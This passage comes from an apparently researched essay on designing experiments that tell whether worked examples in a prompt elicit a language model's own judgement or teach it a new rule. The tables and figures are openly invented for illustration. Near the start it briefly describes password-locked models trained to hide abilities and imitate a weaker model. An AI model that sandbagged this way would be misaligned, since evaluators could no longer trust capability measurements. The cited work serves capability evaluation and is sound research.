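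Neither method worked before that point, so the adjustments probably did not supply the ability themselves. Park and colleagues also put the part of a fully trained model that processes the prompt into earlier versions of the model. These versions produced the right picture from about the same point that the adjustments began to work. The later training seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability that the model already had.

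In a more realistic test with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts did not produce a woman with a hat within two million steps, but adjusting the model internally did. These image models were trained on a few simple concepts, so the timing may not carry over to language models.

Researchers have deliberately built the same situation into language models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do, but a little fine-tuning unlocked these abilities. *The Elicitation Game* introduces a new type of test model that was harder to unlock. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning revealed its hidden ability.

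If a model needs a lot of information from the examples, the reason is therefore ambiguous too. The examples may have taught it something new, or they may have had to undo training that suppressed what it had already learned.

### Scoring the demonstrations in a prompt

These methods concern fine-tuning, but the first part of the EDL calculation carries over to prompts. Each new demonstration takes the place of a training step. The cost of its label, given everything before it, is

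−log₂ p(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

With an open model, a researcher can read these probabilities from a single pass over the prompt. To measure the final test loss, the researcher then adds new questions, one at a time, after the full set of demonstrations.

In the bakery example, the bicycle and lamp inferences are so obvious that the model might give yes a probability of 0.95 for each (an invented figure). The two yes labels would then carry 0.15 bits of information together, and an ideal learner would hardly update on them. If the bakery verdict changed anyway, the change would not have come from information in the labels about the standard. The model might just have repeated the last answer, or the reasoning in the demonstrations might have affected the verdict. A yes label on the soup example, where the model gave yes a probability of 0.42, would carry 1.25 bits and could reasonably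 change how the model interprets "infer".

If a researcher scores only the labels, this calculation treats the chains of thought as part of the questions and leaves out the information in them. That is a problem because, in the sports task, the chains apparently conveyed what "plausible" meant. Scoring every word of the chains wouldn't solve it, because most of the information counted would come from unpredictable wording.

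EDL assumes that the examples and the test items come from the same pool. People usually pick clear examples for a prompt, so their labels take fewer bits to encode than those of typical test items, and EDL can be negative even if the model learned something. To avoid this, the researcher would have to draw the examples at random. The order of the examples also affects the result, so the researcher should average over several orders and many sets of examples.

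Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning. Neither they nor Kane and colleagues tested whether demonstrations in a prompt produce the same rising and falling curves, so their work does not show that a falling curve within a prompt proves elicitation.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tests few-shot prompts whose labels contain no outside information. The labels are the model's own earlier predictions, and its answers are required to be logically consistent. These prompts closed 83–100% of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with many correctly labelled examples. They therefore gave most of the benefit of correct labels without using them, which is good evidence of elicitation on those tasks. However, when the training set for fine-tuning grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, correct labels improved the model more than its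 own labels did.

Demonstrations that the model labelled itself could also help with the bakery question, because their labels can't pass on someone else's standard. If the model answered yes after seeing them, that would support the elicitation reading, as long as the labels weren't mostly yes. If it answered yes only after seeing demonstrations that a person had labelled, the standard more likely came from that person.

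## Which experiment would separate the two explanations?

The experiment has to use items on which the model's own judgement and the rule in the examples predict different answers. Better answers alone can't separate the two explanations, because sensitivity (d′) can rise whether the examples bring out the model's own judgement or teach it the correct rule.

The design below tests one judgement task, the question "Can we infer B from A?". All of its items and results are invented.

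### Diagnostic items

The bicycle and lamp demonstrations fit both the strict and the everyday meaning of "infer", so they can't separate the two explanations. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) calls examples that fit several rules "ambiguous" and compares them with "identifying" examples, which point more clearly to one rule. Two Qwen models answered the same test questions more accurately after identifying examples than after ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. The demonstrations should therefore include cases like the soup, where the two meanings give different answers.

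The test items must also separate the two meanings, and in both directions:

> A: The museum closed at five, and Omar got there at six.
> B: Omar did not see the exhibition that day.

> A: All of the guests left before midnight.
> B: Some of the guests left before midnight.

The museum inference fails on the strict meaning because Omar might also have gone in the morning, though most people would accept it in conversation. The guest inference is strictly valid, but many people would reject it because "some" suggests "not all".

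Suppose the model judges both items strictly without examples, and a researcher then adds demonstrations that follow the everyday meaning. Elicitation predicts that the model will still answer no about the museum and yes about the guests. An induced rule predicts yes about the museum and no about the guests. A bias towards yes predicts yes to both. If added computation is responsible, the answers should match those the model reaches by reasoning without examples. The researcher couldn't tell an induced rule from a bias towards yes using museum items alone, or using the bakery question.

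If the model's own judgement follows the everyday meaning, these demonstrations agree with it, and only strict demonstrations can provide a test. The researcher therefore has to estimate the latent judgement for each item first. The answer to the bare question may not express it, so the estimate takes three steps:

1. Ask about each item in several wordings, without demonstrations or reasoning. Reverse half of them, as in "Would it be a mistake to infer B from A?"
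2. Average the log-odds of accepting the inference, so that a preference for the word "Yes" or "No" cancels out. Subtract any general leaning that remains on undisputed items.
3. With an open model, train a probe on undisputed inferences, run the usual controls, and apply it to the item.

An item is diagnostic if these measures agree on a clear verdict and the rule in the demonstrations gives the opposite one. The researcher should use half of the wordings to select items and the other half to measure the baseline. Otherwise, some verdicts would move back towards the middle because the selection favoured extreme values.

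### The conditions

Prompts that include demonstrations have eight each. The "everyday" and "strict" sets use the same kinds of inference but label the disputed ones differently.

| Condition | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No examples, immediate answer | The starting point |
| No examples, with reasoning (zero-shot CoT) | Reasoning without anything to copy |
| Everyday examples, four yes and four no | The rule, with balanced answers |
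| Everyday examples, six yes and two no, or the reverse | The balance of answers, with the same rule |
| Strict examples, four yes and four no | Whether verdicts follow a rival rule |
| Irrelevant worked examples of equal length | Extra text, answer format and style of reasoning |
| Any of these examples without reasoning | What the answers convey by themselves |
| Reversed question | A preference for the word "Yes" or "No" |
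| One sample against a vote of 21 | Sampling noise |

The irrelevant examples could be yes/no questions about sums, such as whether 17 + 26 is more than 40, with the same balance of yes and no answers. Six choices of examples (including none), with or without reasoning, and two directions of the question make 24 combinations. The researcher can compute the vote from the same samples, without further runs.

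Two further controls are worth adding. One is an instruction that states the everyday meaning outright. If the model can't follow that, its failure to follow the examples isn't evidence about elicitation. The other is a reworded version of the everyday examples, because rewording alone can change a model's answers. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and 14.1% when a sentence was merely paraphrased. The number of changed answers also tended to grow with the share of the text that was reworded, so rewording the everyday examples should alter about as much text as replacing them with strict ones. The replacement has to change clearly more verdicts than the rewording does.

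A researcher can test for added computation by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2023, but newer models can gain from filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18% to 34%. The experiment should use several kinds of filler, because their effects differ. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers slightly improved Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication, while lists of animals or fruits lowered its accuracy to nearly zero.

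### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Elicitation | Induced rule | Response bias | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic items after everyday examples | Verdicts match the latent judgement | Verdicts match the everyday meaning | Same answer to both kinds | Same verdicts as with reasoning alone |
| Strict examples instead of everyday ones | Little change | Disputed verdicts reverse | Little change | Little change |
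| Mostly-yes against mostly-no examples | Little change | Little change | Yes-rate moves on all kinds of item | Little change |
| Irrelevant worked examples | May bring out the judgement | No move towards the everyday meaning | Depends on their balance of answers | Same effect as reasoning alone |
| Reasoning removed | Effect can remain | Effect remains if the answers identify the rule | Effect can remain | Effect disappears |
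| Question reversed | Same inferences accepted | Same inferences accepted | Acceptance moves the other way | Same inferences accepted |

Majority voting magnifies any of these patterns, so the researcher should compare voted answers only with other voted answers. Elicitation and added computation are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Items that need several steps help, because the effect should be larger on them if added computation is the cause. A probe that finds the verdict before the model does any reasoning also helps.

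### Reading the results

Suppose the model's own judgement is strict. The test has 100 museum items, 100 guest items, and 200 items on which both meanings give the same answer, which is yes for half of them and no for the other half. The yes-rates in the table are invented.

| Condition | Museum items | Guest items | Agreed yes | Agreed no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, immediate answer | 12% | 86% | 90% | 8% |
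| No examples, with reasoning | 9% | 91% | 95% | 5% |
| Irrelevant examples, with reasoning | 10% | 90% | 94% | 6% |
| Everyday examples, answers only | 48% | 55% | 94% | 9% |
| Everyday examples, with reasoning | 65% | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| The same, six yes and two no | 70% | 43% | 97% | 16% |
| Strict examples, with reasoning | 6% | 94% | 96% | 4% |

The overall yes-rate barely changes between the immediate answers and the everyday examples with reasoning, rising from 49% to 52.5%. But when the answers are scored by an everyday answer key, accuracy rises from 52% to 77.5% and d′ from 0.1 to 1.5. A researcher who saw that improvement could easily report that worked examples had elicited the model's grasp of everyday inference.

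On the diagnostic items, yes answers rose by 53 points for the museum items and fell by 46 for the guest items, so a general bias toward one answer can't be the main cause. Neither reasoning without examples nor irrelevant examples had this effect, which rules out the added computation and the format as causes. If the examples had elicited the model's own judgement, the strict verdicts would have survived, but most did not. The main change therefore fits only the explanation that the examples taught the model a new rule.

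Other results would favour elicitation. Suppose a second model accepts only 20% of the museum items when asked directly, but the reversed questions and a probe both indicate that its own judgement is yes. Everyday examples raise its acceptance to 80%. If strict examples also raise it, to 72%, the rule in the examples can't be responsible, because the strict rule would give the answer no. If acceptance stays low on items whose agreed answer is no, and the increase persists without reasoning, response bias and added computation can't explain it either.

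### Estimating each component

Real results will probably be mixed. For a rough breakdown, assume that each answer comes from one of four sources. The model follows its own judgement with probability L, follows the rule in the examples with probability R, says yes regardless with probability Y, or says no regardless with probability N. For the first model and the everyday examples, the yes-rates are then

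museum items: R + Y

guest items: L + Y

agreed yes: L + R + Y = 1 − N

agreed no: Y

Subtracting the yes-rate on agreed no items from the museum rate gives R, and subtracting it from the guest rate gives L.

| Condition | Own judgement (L) | Rule (R) | Always yes (Y) | Always no (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, immediate answer | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Everyday examples, answers only | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
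| Everyday examples, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The same, six yes and two no | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Without examples the model has no rule to follow, so the 0.04 in the first row must reflect error, such as items whose latent judgement the researcher got wrong. The everyday examples therefore added about 0.51. Roughly two thirds of that came from the examples' answers alone, and the rest came from their reasoning. Making most of the examples' answers "yes" added 0.06 to Y and hardly changed R.

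The four values should add up to one. If they don't, the simple breakdown is wrong, perhaps because both the model's own judgement and the rule influence a single answer. An R of 0.55 could mean that the model follows the rule every time on 55% of the items or 55% of the time on every item, and sampling each item repeatedly shows which is true.

A regression can handle all the conditions together:

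ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = b₀ + b₁·own + b₂·rule + b₃·balance + item + example set

Here "own" and "rule" are +1 for yes and −1 for no, "rule" is 0 when the prompt teaches no rule, and "balance" is the number of yes examples minus the number of no examples. The last two terms let items and example sets differ. Fitting the model separately to answers given with and without reasoning shows whether reasoning changes the weights. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends models of this type, partly because they separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models NIST studied were less consistent on individual questions in a test of whether arguments are valid than in a test about simple tables, although average accuracy was roughly 83% on both. Repeated samples are therefore especially useful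 for judgements about inference.

### How many items, example sets and models?

With 100 items of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the R of 0.55 is about 0.11, so the experiment could detect the large shift above but not a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in a yes-rate near 50%, a researcher needs about 390 items per condition if the conditions use different items, or about 155 if they use the same items and one verdict in five changes.

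More items don't help if the result depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains. Suppose R varies between sets of demonstrations with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its average then has a standard error of almost 6 points over three sets and 2 points over 25. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* averages over 500 random sets. Drawing a new set, in a new random order, for each item covers many sets with less computation. Even so, 24 combinations, 400 items and 21 samples require about 200,000 answers per model.

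The researcher should test several model families and report the results for each separately, because an average could hide opposite effects. At least one model should be open, so that the researcher can check estimates from sampled answers against the model's actual probabilities.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

This design leaves many choices open, including the wordings, the examples and the threshold for a clear latent judgement. Someone who tried enough combinations could probably find support for either explanation. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured this risk on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. In 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other, a combination that produced a false effect in one model did not produce one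 in the next model released.

One proposal is to register the whole analysis publicly and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This works here if the researcher registers the procedure for finding diagnostic items rather than a fixed list of them, because the new model may have different latent judgements. The registration should also state what counts as a valid answer and which results would count against each explanation.

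Pilot work needs its own items. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends separate items for exploration, tuning and the final test. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning as a starting point, but an experiment that compares fixed prompts needs little tuning and can keep most of its items for the final test.

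### Testing through an interface

Companies often let researchers use a model only through an interface that hides its probabilities. Researchers can estimate them only roughly from repeated answers. With 21 samples, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points, and a model that answers no all 21 times could still have a 13% chance of answering yes. Small shifts in probability may not show up in the answers at all. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies, Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" moved by about 0.5, but the share of changed answers was only 0.7 points higher than with a paraphrase.

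Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem because the researcher can't cut it, replace it or check which meaning of "infer" the model used. Many interfaces have a setting for reasoning effort, but the model may still reason at the lowest level. Without probes or a reliable way to turn reasoning off, the researcher can't easily separate elicitation from added computation. The researcher can still get good evidence for or against an induced rule from a closed model by comparing everyday with strict examples, changing the balance of answers and reversing the question, because these tests need only the final answers.

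Providers can also change a model without notice or ignore a requested temperature. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes some precautions. Its program checked the model's version after every call, stopped if the version had changed, and started a new session for each stage. It requested a temperature of zero. If a provider didn't offer that setting, it used the default and recorded this. Answers can vary even at zero for technical reasons on the provider's side, so repeated trials are still necessary.

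### The closest published designs

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) come closest to such an experiment in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 balanced examples that fitted two rules equally well, then tested the models on items where the rules disagreed. In an inference task, for instance, the answers could depend on whether one text followed from the other or on whether the texts came from government documents or fiction.

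By default, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative rules on 30.5% of items, averaged over all tasks. When Si and colleagues added a sentence to each example explaining its label by the alternative rule, this rose by 33.8 points. The questions and labels still fitted both rules, so the written explanations must have caused the change. This is direct evidence that the reasoning in worked examples can supply a rule. The increase ranged from 3.1 points for a rule about shared words to 47.7 for the rule about government documents and fiction.

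Their main comparison has no zero-shot condition, so it shows which rule the model prefers after seeing examples, but not what the model judged before seeing them. It also lacks reversed questions, self-consistency votes and irrelevant examples of equal length. The labels were 0 and 1, which avoids a preference for "yes" or "no", but Pan and colleagues found that models tend to associate even "0" with a negative meaning.

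Yang and colleagues used the best baseline for general sensitivity to wording, which is to compare each edit with paraphrases. They found that repeating the same prompt isn't an adequate substitute. In 14 of 24 comparisons, an edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those effects disappeared against the paraphrase baseline. Their experiments edited the question itself and did not compare examples that teach different rules.

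In an open model, a researcher could also look for the components inside the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) used either to recognise a task or to learn one. It then disables these heads when the examples in the prompt have flipped labels. Using this method with the everyday and strict examples might show whether the model was choosing a familiar meaning or learning a new mapping.

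Official guidance on elicitation is for evaluators who want to know the most a dangerous model could do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, and the international network's guidance uses nearly the same words. These evaluators don't need to separate unlocking from enhancing. The institute asks for a baseline, a pilot study and protection against leaked test data, and the network adds repeated trials and careful records of every setting. Neither document includes rival-rule examples, irrelevant examples or a measure of the model's judgement before prompting.
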